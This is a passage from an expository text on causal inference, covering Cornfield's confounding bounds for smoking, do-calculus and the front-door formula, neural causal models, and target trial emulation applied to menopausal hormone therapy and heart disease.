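p₁/p₀ ≥ R₁/R₀

If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker had it, no more than one non-smoker in nine could have it. Zwahlen notes that the ratio for heavy smokers was about 60, which would mean that at most one non-smoker in sixty could have the gene.

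A ratio of exactly nine would be enough only if people without the gene never got lung cancer. If half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk by ten, the gene is five times as common among smokers, but it makes lung cancer only 2.9 times as common among them.

The gene's own effect must also be large. Smokers' average risk is at most a and non-smokers' is at least b, so a/b must be at least R₁/R₀. Poole points out in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that many writers credit this result to Cornfield's group, although others proved it later.

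Geneticists have since found a common cause of the kind Fisher proposed. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes variants on chromosome 15 that affect both how people smoke and their risk of lung cancer at a given level of smoking. Having two copies instead of none multiplies the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7. That effect is far too small to explain a 1964 study that matched 36,975 smokers with similar non-smokers and found 9.17 times as many lung-cancer deaths among the smokers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.04 to 18.28, so even at the low end, a hidden gene would have to be about five times as common among smokers to explain the difference.

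Cornfield's bound specifies how strongly a confounder would have to be associated with smoking to explain the whole link with lung cancer, and Fisher's supporters did not find one that met it. This does not prove that smoking causes cancer. Cornfield's group also relied on the similar results across populations and study designs, and on the rise in risk with the amount smoked.

A large association can still mislead when researchers have not measured an obvious confounder. Zhang and Small cite a 1976 study in which 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C survived for about 210 days on average, against 50 days for 1,000 similar patients who did not. Later trials found no benefit. The study had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and doctors had apparently declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the disease.

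Ratios are also not the only way to limit a hidden cause. One study found that 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. Bad temper was therefore about 2.6 times as common among smokers, too little to explain their lung cancer but apparently enough to explain their deaths from coronary disease, which were only 1.7 times as frequent. But subtracting the two original equations gives

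R₁ − R₀ = (p₁ − p₀)(a − b)

Since a − b cannot be more than 1, p₁ − p₀ must be at least R₁ − R₀. Poole estimates that smokers' risk of dying from coronary disease during a 44-month study was 1.3 percentage points higher than non-smokers'. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers, so it could not explain the whole difference even if it killed everyone who had it. Cornfield's group derived this equation but thought it useless. Poole suspects that their dismissal of it delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease. The US Surgeon General did not state that conclusion without qualification until 1979.

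### Two models with the same data

Cornfield's argument depends on a judgement about which hidden causes are plausible, because the smoking data alone cannot rule one out. To show this exactly with a smaller example, let X be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y equal X 90% of the time.

In model A, X causes Y. The program tosses a coin to get X, then copies X to Y with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives Y the opposite value. In model B, the program tosses a hidden coin H and copies it to X. It then sets Y from H by the same 0.9 rule, so X does not appear in the equation for Y.

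| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Setting X to 1 in model B doesn't change H, which is still 1 half the time, so the probability that Y is 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The models produce the same records no matter how many are collected, so no learner can use them to tell which model is right. Models that combine a real effect with a hidden cause give other answers. The records limit P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) only to between 0.45 and 0.95, by the same reasoning that put the hospital's recovery rate between 29% and 79%.

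An experiment would distinguish model A from model B, but experiments leave other questions open. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a large randomized drug trial recover, with or without the drug. The drug may affect no one, and half of all patients would recover anyway. Or it may cure half the patients, who would otherwise have stayed ill, and harm the other half, who would otherwise have recovered. Every randomized trial of the drug will show 50% recovery in both arms in either case.

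The difference matters to a patient who took the drug and recovered, because this patient would have recovered without it in the first story but not in the second. It also matters to researchers, because if the second story is true and they can find a test for who benefits, doctors could cure everyone by giving the drug to only half the patients. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use a model structured like the second story to show that experiments can reveal nothing about a system whose counterfactuals are far from trivial.

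### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are typical, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

For a structural causal model M, let L₁(M) be all the probabilities of what an observer would see, L₂(M) all the probabilities of what would follow each possible intervention, and L₃(M) all the counterfactual probabilities. Let M* be the true model, and let level j be higher than level i. Level j *collapses* to level i relative to M* if every structural causal model M with Lᵢ(M) = Lᵢ(M*) also has Lⱼ(M) = Lⱼ(M*). Complete knowledge of level i would then be enough to answer every question at level j.

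The theorem is that, for any such pair of levels, the set of models for which the higher level collapses to the lower has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a square has zero area, so a dart thrown at random at the square will almost surely miss the line. In this sense, the levels stay distinct for "almost all" models, where models with identical counterfactual probabilities count as one.

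There are exceptions, such as when everyone recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it. A trial then settles what would have happened to each patient. But if the rates are 99% and 1%, the share of patients whom the drug cures could be anything from 98% to 99%. The theorem does not measure how much remains unknown, which can be very small, as it is here. When the higher level fails to collapse, at least one question at that level lacks an answer, but others may still have one.

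Ibeling and Icard, who helped prove the original theorem, also proved a topological version. It implies that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to let people generally work out counterfactual probabilities from experiments. This holds even when the order in which the variables occur is known.

The theorem applies to someone who assumes nothing about the model, so it does not conflict with the hospital example, where the graph supplied assumptions.

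### Neural networks and the same limit

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why a neural network would not learn the causal model that generated its training records, even if it had a great many records and was large enough to approximate practically any function.

Xia and colleagues define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables can share a random number, which then acts as a hidden common cause. They prove that for every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model yields the same answers at all three levels, and they therefore call neural causal models fully expressive.

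But many other neural causal models fit the same observational data and give different answers about interventions, so there is no reason to expect training on those data to produce the right one. One network could reproduce model A of the two coins and another could reproduce model B, with the same loss. Xia and colleagues prove that the causal hierarchy theorem holds for neural causal models too.

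They solve this by building a causal graph into the networks. Each variable's network receives only that variable's direct causes in the graph, and variables share random numbers only where the graph allows a hidden common cause. The algorithm then trains two models under these constraints. Both must fit the data, but one makes the causal effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. If the two effects are equal, the effect is identifiable and their shared value is the estimate. If not, the graph and the data are insufficient to determine the effect.

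For the two coins, if the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, both models must give 0.9. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, one model can give 0.45 and the other 0.95. Simulations supported the method, but it assumes the graph is correct, and a wrong graph can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. The graph has to come from knowledge of the subject or from methods that try to learn it from data, and those methods need their own assumptions.

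### The rules of do-calculus

An analyst with a causal graph can often determine, without training a model, whether an effect is identifiable. In 1995 Pearl published do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. If the rules can remove every "do" from an expression, the analyst can estimate it from observational data.

In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are sets of variables, some of which may be empty. Two sets are *separated* by others if those block every path between them, where "block" has the same meaning as in the back-door criterion.

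**Rule 1: dropping an observation.** If X and W separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X, then

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

After the intervention on X, learning Z adds nothing to what W already tells us about Y.

**Rule 2: replacing an action with an observation.** If X and W separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z, then

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

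Deleting the arrows out of Z removes its effects, so any remaining association between Z and Y comes through back-door paths. If these are all blocked, Y has the same distribution whether we observe Z at a value or set it to that value.

**Rule 3: dropping an action.** Delete all arrows into X. Then delete the arrows into those members of Z that have no direct or indirect effect on W in the graph that remains. If X and W separate Y from Z in the result, then

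P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

In this case, setting Z makes no difference to Y.

The adjustment formula for the hospital follows in three lines, with x as treatment, y as recovery and z as severity:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second follows from rule 2, because severity blocks the only back-door path from treatment to recovery. The third follows from rule 3, because treatment does not affect how ill patients were beforehand.

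Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that the rules are also complete, and Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved it independently. If a graph and unlimited observational data determine an effect, some sequence of the three rules leads to a formula for it. If no sequence does, two models exist that fit the same graph and data but have different effects. Models A and B are such a pair for a graph in which X affects Y and a hidden variable may affect both.

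The rules are complete when the graph is the only assumption. An analyst who also assumes that every equation is linear, for example, can sometimes identify effects that the rules cannot. The rules don't specify the order in which to apply them, but later algorithms find the formula or establish that none exists.

### Tar deposits and the front-door formula

Do-calculus can sometimes identify an effect even when nobody has measured the confounder. Pearl's best-known example uses Fisher's hidden gene. In the graph, the gene affects smoking and cancer, smoking affects the amount of tar in the lungs, and tar affects cancer:

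smoking → tar → cancer, with smoking ← gene → cancer

Researchers can't adjust for the gene without data on it. But suppose they can measure tar, and that smoking affects cancer only through tar. Suppose also that smoking and tar have no hidden common cause, and that tar and cancer have none except the gene, which affects tar only through smoking.

Let x be smoking, m tar and y cancer. The derivation first splits the effect by the amount of tar:

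P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m)

The only back-door path from smoking to tar goes through the gene and cancer. Cancer is a collider on this path and blocks it, so rule 2 gives

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

For the other factor, rule 2 replaces observing tar with setting it, and rule 3 then removes the action on smoking, which affects cancer only through tar:

P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m))

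The effect of tar on cancer still has a back-door path, from tar back to smoking, then to the gene and on to cancer. Smoking blocks this path, so we can adjust for it:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The symbol x′ runs over smokers and non-smokers, whichever value of x we are setting. Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

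Every term on the right is available from records of smoking, tar and cancer. Suppose half the population smokes and the records are as follows. The numbers are invented, and the cancer rates are far above real ones.

| | Share with tar | Cancer with tar | Cancer without tar | Cancer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Non-smokers | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

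The observed difference between smokers and non-smokers is 0.40. To find the causal difference, we first calculate the effect of tar:

P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.50

P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30

We then weight these by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar:

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48

P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32

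Smoking therefore raises the risk by 0.16, less than half the observed difference.

We can check this against a complete model that generates the same records. Half the population has the gene, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The risk of cancer is 0.10, plus 0.20 for tar and 0.40 for the gene. If everyone smoked, the risk would be 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.48, and if nobody did, it would be 0.32. The front-door formula gives these same risks without data on the gene.

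But another model also generates exactly these records. It has no gene, and the risk is 0.18, plus 0.20 for tar and 0.24 for smoking itself, through some route other than tar. In this model, smoking raises the risk by the full 0.40. An analyst cannot tell from the table whether 0.16 or 0.40 is correct. That depends on whether smoking has a direct arrow to cancer, and researchers would need biological knowledge or new measurements to decide.

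### Pearl on learning machines

The front-door formula shows how Pearl divides the work between causal models and statistical learning. Pearl describes an "inference engine" that uses assumptions to turn a question into a formula, then uses data to calculate the result. Deep learning is well suited to the second step. In a realistic version of the tar example, a network could estimate P(y | m, x′) from hundreds of measurements, but someone would still need a graph to know that this term should be estimated.

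Pearl argues that learners without a causal model can't reason about actions, experiments and explanations because they are confined to the level of association. In 2018 he wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Records from a country without a ban show who smokes and who gets cancer, but not what people would do if cigarettes became illegal.

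The causal hierarchy theorem supports this argument for learners that have only passively collected data and make no causal assumptions. A learner trained on randomised trials has data from the level of intervention, so the theorem does not rule out predicting the effects of the treatments in those trials, but it still limits what the learner can infer about counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues also place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and observes the results, at the level of intervention. The necessary assumptions can be stated without a graph, and someone who assumes no unmeasured confounding can do the hospital calculation without drawing one. Pearl later qualified the argument for language models, because the text they train on already contains causal knowledge that people have put there.

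### Are the graphs believable?

Most economists use potential outcomes instead of graphs. Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on causal inference, defended this preference in a 2020 review, *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*. He complained that writing on graphs relies heavily on toy examples and offers few convincing applications to the problems economists study.

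In the tar example, tobacco smoke might harm the lungs in ways that measured tar does not capture, and people with dirty jobs might be more likely both to smoke and to have tar in their lungs. If either is true, the formula can give the wrong answer. Researchers who use larger graphs must defend many more missing arrows, and in an economy it is hard to be confident that one variable has no effect on another.

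Imbens also argued that graphs leave out assumptions that economists find useful. For example, economists have used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected later earnings. If the lottery affected earnings only through service, and being called up made no one less likely to serve, the data identify the average effect for the men who served because of the lottery. The second assumption is easy to write in potential outcomes, but arrows alone don't express it. Ordinary causal graphs also have no cycles, which makes them awkward for markets, where price and quantity determine each other.

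Pearl replies that economists also rely on missing arrows, whether or not they draw them. Anyone who uses the draft lottery has to assume that it affected earnings only through military service, which would be false if, for example, men stayed in college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result. Drawing the graph makes this assumption easier to see and dispute without making it less believable. Pearl attributes economists' reluctance to draw graphs to habit. The assumption that a draft-eligible number kept nobody from serving who would otherwise have served can also be added to a graph as a separate condition, though do-calculus alone will not use it.

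In 2018 the political scientists Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin showed that the front-door formula can be a useful alternative to ordinary adjustment even when its assumptions fail, and illustrated this with data from a job-training study. Their work weakens the objection that the formula has no practical use, but one application does not show that suitable mediators are common.

The history of smoking research gives Imbens's argument some support. The US Surgeon General's committee concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, three decades before do-calculus existed. Cornfield's argument relied on the size of the association, which an arrow in a causal graph does not record. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on a statistics blog, similarly argues that causal graphs contain yes-or-no claims about what affects what, and that statistics and machine learning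 are needed to estimate how much. But Cornfield's group first had to spell out a causal structure in which a gene affects both smoking and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer. They needed that structure to calculate how strong the gene's effects would have to be to explain the association.

The two notations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, discuss graphs, potential outcomes and structural equations together, along with single-world intervention graphs, which put potential outcomes on the graph itself. To draw one for the hospital, we split treatment into two nodes. The node X is the treatment the doctors would have chosen, and it keeps the arrow from severity. The node x is the treatment we set, and it keeps the arrow to recovery, now labelled Y(x). The only path between X and Y(x) goes through severity,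 so among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice is unrelated to how each patient would respond. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

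## Hormone therapy and heart disease: observational studies against a randomised trial

Many observational studies of hormone therapy after menopause and a later, large randomised trial had opposite results for heart disease. Researchers could not run such a trial of smoking, so the argument about lung cancer had to rest on observational data.

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that the body stops making at menopause, which relieves symptoms such as hot flushes. Women who still have a uterus normally also take a second hormone, a progestin. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, recounts that American prescriptions more than doubled between 1982 and 1992, partly because studies suggested that the therapy also protected the heart. A 1998 meta-analysis pooled those studies and put the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for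 the combined therapy, meaning that women on combined therapy got heart disease about a third less often than other women.

The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined therapy or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years of follow-up, it reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. This means that among women still free of the disease, new cases appeared at a 29% higher rate in the therapy group than in the placebo group. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on heart disease.

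### Why the studies disagreed

One explanation is confounding. Women who chose hormone therapy may have been healthier, or more careful about their health, than women who did not. Toh and Manson (2012), in *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data*, call this the healthy user effect and think it explains at least part of the apparent benefit in some studies.

Another problem is that many studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. Suppose 10,000 women start the therapy and 10,000 similar women don't. In each group, 1,000 women have diseased arteries. During the first two years, the therapy raises these women's risk of a heart attack from 20% to 50%. After that it has no effect on anyone. Women with healthy arteries have a 1% risk in each two-year period, with or without the therapy. Counting only first heart attacks gives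 these results:

| Period | Therapy | No therapy | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 590 of 10,000 (5.9%) | 290 of 10,000 (2.9%) | 2.03 |
| Next two years | 189 of 9,410 (2.0%) | 249 of 9,710 (2.6%) | 0.78 |
| All four years | 779 of 10,000 (7.8%) | 539 of 10,000 (5.4%) | 1.45 |

A study that enrols women after two years, and only those who have not had a heart attack, covers only the middle row. The therapy appears to cut the risk by 22%, although it has prevented no heart attacks and has caused 300 extra ones. It appears to help because only 500 women with diseased arteries remain in the therapy group, compared with 800 in the other. Both the therapy and the state of a woman's arteries affect whether she gets through the first two years without a heart attack, so selecting only women who did creates the same kind of bias as Berkson's paradox.

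The real trial showed a similar pattern, with a hazard ratio of 1.55 in the first two years and 1.07 afterwards. The Women's Health Initiative also ran an observational study alongside its trials, which allowed a direct comparison. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) found that after adjusting for age, the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower than the trial's. After they also adjusted for other confounders and for how long each woman had been on the therapy, the two sets of estimates were fairly similar, though some difference remained for stroke. Toh and Manson point out that this analysis still missed heart attacks that happened after a woman started therapy but before she joined the study.

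The women also differed in age. Two-thirds of the trial's participants were over 60, whereas most women in the observational studies had started therapy around menopause. According to the *timing hypothesis*, oestrogen may help arteries that are still healthy but trigger heart attacks in women who already have advanced plaque (fatty deposits that narrow the arteries). If so, both sets of results could be correct for the women studied.

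The trial tested one combined pill, while most of the earlier studies looked at oestrogen alone. This difference can't explain much of the conflict, because the 1998 meta-analysis found an apparent benefit for combined therapy too.

### Reanalysing the nurses' records as a trial

The Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American study, was among those that had suggested a benefit. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed its records as a sequence of small trials. For each trial, they followed the women who were eligible at that point, comparing those who started combined therapy with those who did not. They ignored any later changes in treatment, as in the *intention-to-treat* analysis that the Women's Health Initiative used. This kind of analysis estimates the effect of starting a treatment rather than of staying on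 it.

Toh and Manson set the results beside the trial's. The figures are hazard ratios for coronary heart disease, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Women and period | Randomised trial | Nurses, analysed as a trial |
|---|---|---|
| All women, whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99–1.52) | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| All women, first two years | 1.55 (1.09–2.20) | 1.43 (0.92–2.23) |
| All women, after two years | 1.07 (0.81–1.40) | 0.91 (0.72–1.16) |
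| Under 10 years since menopause | 0.89 (0.55–1.46) | 0.88 (0.63–1.21) |
| 10 or more years since menopause | 1.44 (1.10–1.87) | 1.13 (0.85–1.49) |

The large apparent benefit is gone, and the early rise in risk, which the older comparisons of current users could not show, is now visible. The overall figures still differ, but Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining difference. Time since menopause cannot explain it alone, since no weighted average of 0.88 and 1.13 equals 1.23. Follow-up matters because a shorter study gives more weight to the first years, when risk is higher. Chance could also be responsible, as a difference this large would occur about 15% of the time if the two true ratios were equal. The intervals are also wide enough to allow for some unmeasured confounding.

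Many women stop taking a drug they have started, so Hernán and colleagues also estimated the effect of continuing. The hazard ratio for the first two years rose from 1.42 in their main analysis to 1.61, as we would expect if the therapy causes the early heart attacks. This estimate depends on measuring the reasons women stop.

### Why a better predictor would not have helped

A neural network trained on the invented women's records from the third year onwards would have learned risks of 2.0% with therapy and 2.6% without. As with the asthma rule, tests on held-out cases would not have revealed the problem. If the network also had a scan of each woman's arteries, it would have learned that therapy made no difference among women with similar arteries. That is true of the third and fourth years, but it doesn't help a woman decide whether to start therapy, because the 300 extra heart attacks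 happened before the records began. No model can infer them from data on the women who remained.

Flexibility helps with recorded confounders. A network might learn that diet matters more for smokers, for example, and adjust for both more accurately than a simple regression would. But it still requires measured confounders and overlap as much as any other method.

Changing which women were compared and when follow-up began changed the result from the nurses' data. Machine learning can help in a study that gets these choices right, for example by estimating how likely each woman was to start therapy.

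### Target trial emulation

In 2016 Miguel Hernán and James Robins turned this approach into a general procedure called *target trial emulation*. Researchers write down the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it as closely as their records allow. A large example is *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), which used Sweden's national health registers.

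The protocol begins with eligibility. Johansson and colleagues included women aged 50 to 58 who had collected no hormone therapy in the previous two years and had no history of cardiovascular disease, cancer or surgery to remove the uterus or both ovaries. The two-year rule excludes current users. Each criterion must use only information available on the day a woman entered the study. Requiring at least a year of treatment after entry, for example, would again select survivors.

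The treatment strategies are to start one of seven kinds of therapy, including pills, patches and a synthetic hormone called tibolone, or to start none. A doctor could offer any of these options but could not offer "having ever used hormones", so it is unclear what intervention an estimate of the effect of past use would describe.

In a real trial, a random draw would then assign the treatments. In the emulation, each woman's group depends on what she collected from the pharmacy that month, so the researchers have to adjust for confounding. They did this with inverse probability weighting, which gives each person the weight

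1 / P(treatment received | measured characteristics)

In the invented hospital, doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Each of the 400 treated severe patients gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so together they count as 500 people. Each of the 100 treated mild patients gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so they also count as 500. Among the treated, 200 severe and 90 mild patients recovered, which gives a weighted total of 200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 700 recoveries out of 1,000, the same 70% that the adjustment formula gave.

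Johansson and colleagues drew a causal graph to decide which variables to adjust for. They had data on age, calendar year, education, region, place of birth, and use of drugs for diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure, but not on smoking or body weight.

Follow-up must start when a woman meets the criteria and her treatment group is settled. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) trace several biases to studies in which these three events happen at different times. One is immortal time bias, and Suissa shows how large it can be with a Canadian study of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease. The study counted patients as users from the day they left hospital if they collected the drug at any time in the next 90 days. A patient who died on day 20 without having collected it counted as a non-user, while anyone who collected it on day 45 had the previous 45 days counted as survival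 on the drug.

Suissa works through this with rounded numbers. Users and non-users each had 9,000 person-years of follow-up, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users, so the drug seemed to cut the death rate by 29%. But 1,500 of the users' person-years came before they had the drug. Moving these to the non-users makes the two death rates equal, with 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years for users and 1,400 in 10,500 for non-users. A later randomised trial found no reduction in deaths from inhaled steroids alone. Suissa reports that many of the hormone studies had similar flaws.

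With a single starting month, the Swedish researchers would have had only 331 women starting therapy and eight cardiovascular events among them. So they started a new trial every month from July 2007 to December 2018 and pooled all 138. A woman who did not start therapy in one month could enter again the next, and the researchers allowed for these repeats when calculating the confidence intervals. The trials included 919,614 women, of whom 77,512 started therapy.

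The outcome was a first diagnosis of heart disease, stroke or a blood clot in a vein within two years, taken from hospital and death registers. One analysis was *intention-to-treat*. The other, a *per-protocol* analysis, followed women only while they kept to their initial strategy, and used further weights to adjust for measured differences between those who kept to it and those who did not. The per-protocol analysis matters because 46% of the women who started therapy had stopped within a year.

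Women who started the most common combined pill had a hazard ratio of 1.21 (1.00–1.46) for ischaemic heart disease, and 1.27 in the per-protocol analysis. The hazard ratio for blood clots was 1.61, which corresponds to roughly 1.7 extra cases per 1,000 women in the first year. Tibolone raised the combined risk of heart disease and stroke by about half. Johansson and colleagues found no increase in heart disease or stroke with patches.

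The clot result agrees with the Women's Health Initiative and is large enough to be fairly convincing. The heart disease result is weaker, because Cornfield's bound excludes very little when the ratio is 1.21, and smoking and weight both affect the heart. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because women who started therapy were better educated, which suggests better health, but were also more likely to be taking heart drugs.

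### How often emulations match real trials

The hormone studies are only one case, and Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result before they began. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tested the method on 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team chose trials that looked feasible to copy, registered each protocol before comparing outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

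They measured agreement in several ways. *Estimate agreement* means that the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. *Significance agreement* means, roughly, that both studies lead to the same verdict on whether the drugs differ. The *standardised difference* is

z = (θ_trial − θ_emulation) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_emulation)

where θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ is its standard error. The studies agree if z is between −1.96 and 1.96. By this measure, the 1998 estimate for combined hormone therapy and the 2002 trial were 4.0 apart, while the reanalysed nurses' data and the trial were 1.4 apart. Imprecise studies pass this test easily, because a large σ makes z small.

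Across the 32 trials, 66% of emulations met estimate agreement, 75% significance agreement (sometimes only partly) and 75% standardised-difference agreement. In the 16 cases where the team could closely copy the trial's design, the figures were 88%, 94% and 88%. In the other 16, they were 50%, 56% and 69%. The researchers defined "closely" only afterwards, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall result.

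Two of the trials had not reported results when the team finished its emulations, and the predictions for both met all three criteria. For one of them, the criteria were easy to meet because the trial's confidence interval was wide, from 0.59 to 2.79.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed a wider set of 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of RCT-DUPLICATE's. Standardised-difference agreement was 79% and estimate agreement was 69%. Emulations showed no overall tendency to give higher or lower estimates than trials. The correlation between their estimates was only 0.58, compared with 0.82 in RCT-DUPLICATE, but it was 0.83 for the 62 close emulations.

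These rates may overstate how well the method works. Nearly all the emulations were done after the trial's results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, so researchers could have adjusted their choices until the results matched, or left failed emulations unpublished. The review cites an earlier analysis of 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to exaggerate the treatments' effect on mortality, though they were not explicit emulations.

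Emulations of cancer trials agree with the original trials less often. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 9 of 21 emulations agreed with their trials on both the estimate and its statistical significance, compared with 19 of 32 in RCT-DUPLICATE when partial agreement on significance is counted. Cancer trials have many entry conditions, such as blood counts and organ function, and the emulations in the review could apply only 40% of them. Of 54 cancer treatment studies that used the target trial approach, 30 were still open to immortal time bias, so a study described as a target trial emulation may still start follow-up at the wrong time.

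### When confounding is to blame

An emulation can differ from its trial for reasons other than confounding. In RCT-DUPLICATE, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease found a ratio of 0.85, while its emulation found 1.13. Patients in the trial had to stop their existing treatment when they joined, which can itself cause flare-ups, but patients in the claims data did not, so the two studies measured different effects. In three trials of drugs that prevent clots after a heart attack or similar emergency, treatment began in hospital, but claims data show drugs only from discharge onwards. The emulations therefore missed everyone who died before going home.

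Confounding better explains why insurance claims data disagreed with a diabetes trial called SAVOR-TIMI. The trial found no effect on heart disease, with a hazard ratio of 1.00, while the claims data gave 0.65 before adjustment and only 0.81 after it. Claims data contain no placebo group, so the team had compared the new drug with a much cheaper, older class of drugs. They expected the two groups of patients to differ in wealth, which claims data record poorly.

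Researchers can look for leftover confounding by checking an outcome that the drug should not affect. In one of the clot-prevention emulations, patients on the newer drug had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia, which suggests that they were healthier to begin with. But five of the six emulations that failed such a check still agreed well with their trials on the main outcome, so the check is only a rough guide.

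Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three features of the trials could account for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier treatment on entry, and using drugs that take a long time to work. If that held generally, confounding would be a minor problem in well-designed emulations. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers chose this combination of features from 1,024 using only 29 pairs. In the larger 2026 review, a model built from similar features explained about 10% of the variation.

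Agreement does not prove that confounding is absent either, since two errors can cancel out. Most of the emulations compared one active drug with another. Patients who get one of two similar drugs tend to be more alike than treated and untreated patients, so studies that compare hormone therapy with no therapy are likely to have a lower success rate.

### The 2025 decision on warnings

On 10 November 2025 the US health department announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would start removing boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, from hormone therapies for menopause (HHS, 2025). The FDA had added the warnings after the 2002 trial. Officials argued that the therapy carries few risks for women who start it before 60 and within ten years of menopause. The agency also cited data suggesting that starting early may lower cardiovascular risk by 25–50% (Urology Times, 2025).

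That range includes the estimates from 1998. *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, notes that none of the studies cited to support the change was a large placebo-controlled randomised trial, and that the FDA consulted an informal expert panel instead of holding a formal advisory committee meeting.

The randomised evidence on women who start hormone therapy soon after menopause is imprecise. For those within ten years of menopause, the Women's Health Initiative found a hazard ratio of 0.89, which is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in heart disease to a 46% increase. When Toh and Manson divided the same women by age instead, those in their fifties had a ratio of 1.30, with an interval from 0.79 to 2.15. The Swedish study, in women of about the same age, found slightly more heart disease with the common combined pill.

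This is a reasonable basis for telling a 52-year-old with hot flushes that the average result for women in their sixties may not apply to her, but a poor one for telling her that hormones will protect her heart. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* reports that the FDA approved revised labels for three oestrogen patches on 30 October 2026, with the warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer removed from the boxed warning but kept elsewhere in the labelling.

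## Job training: using machine learning to estimate the effect of a programme

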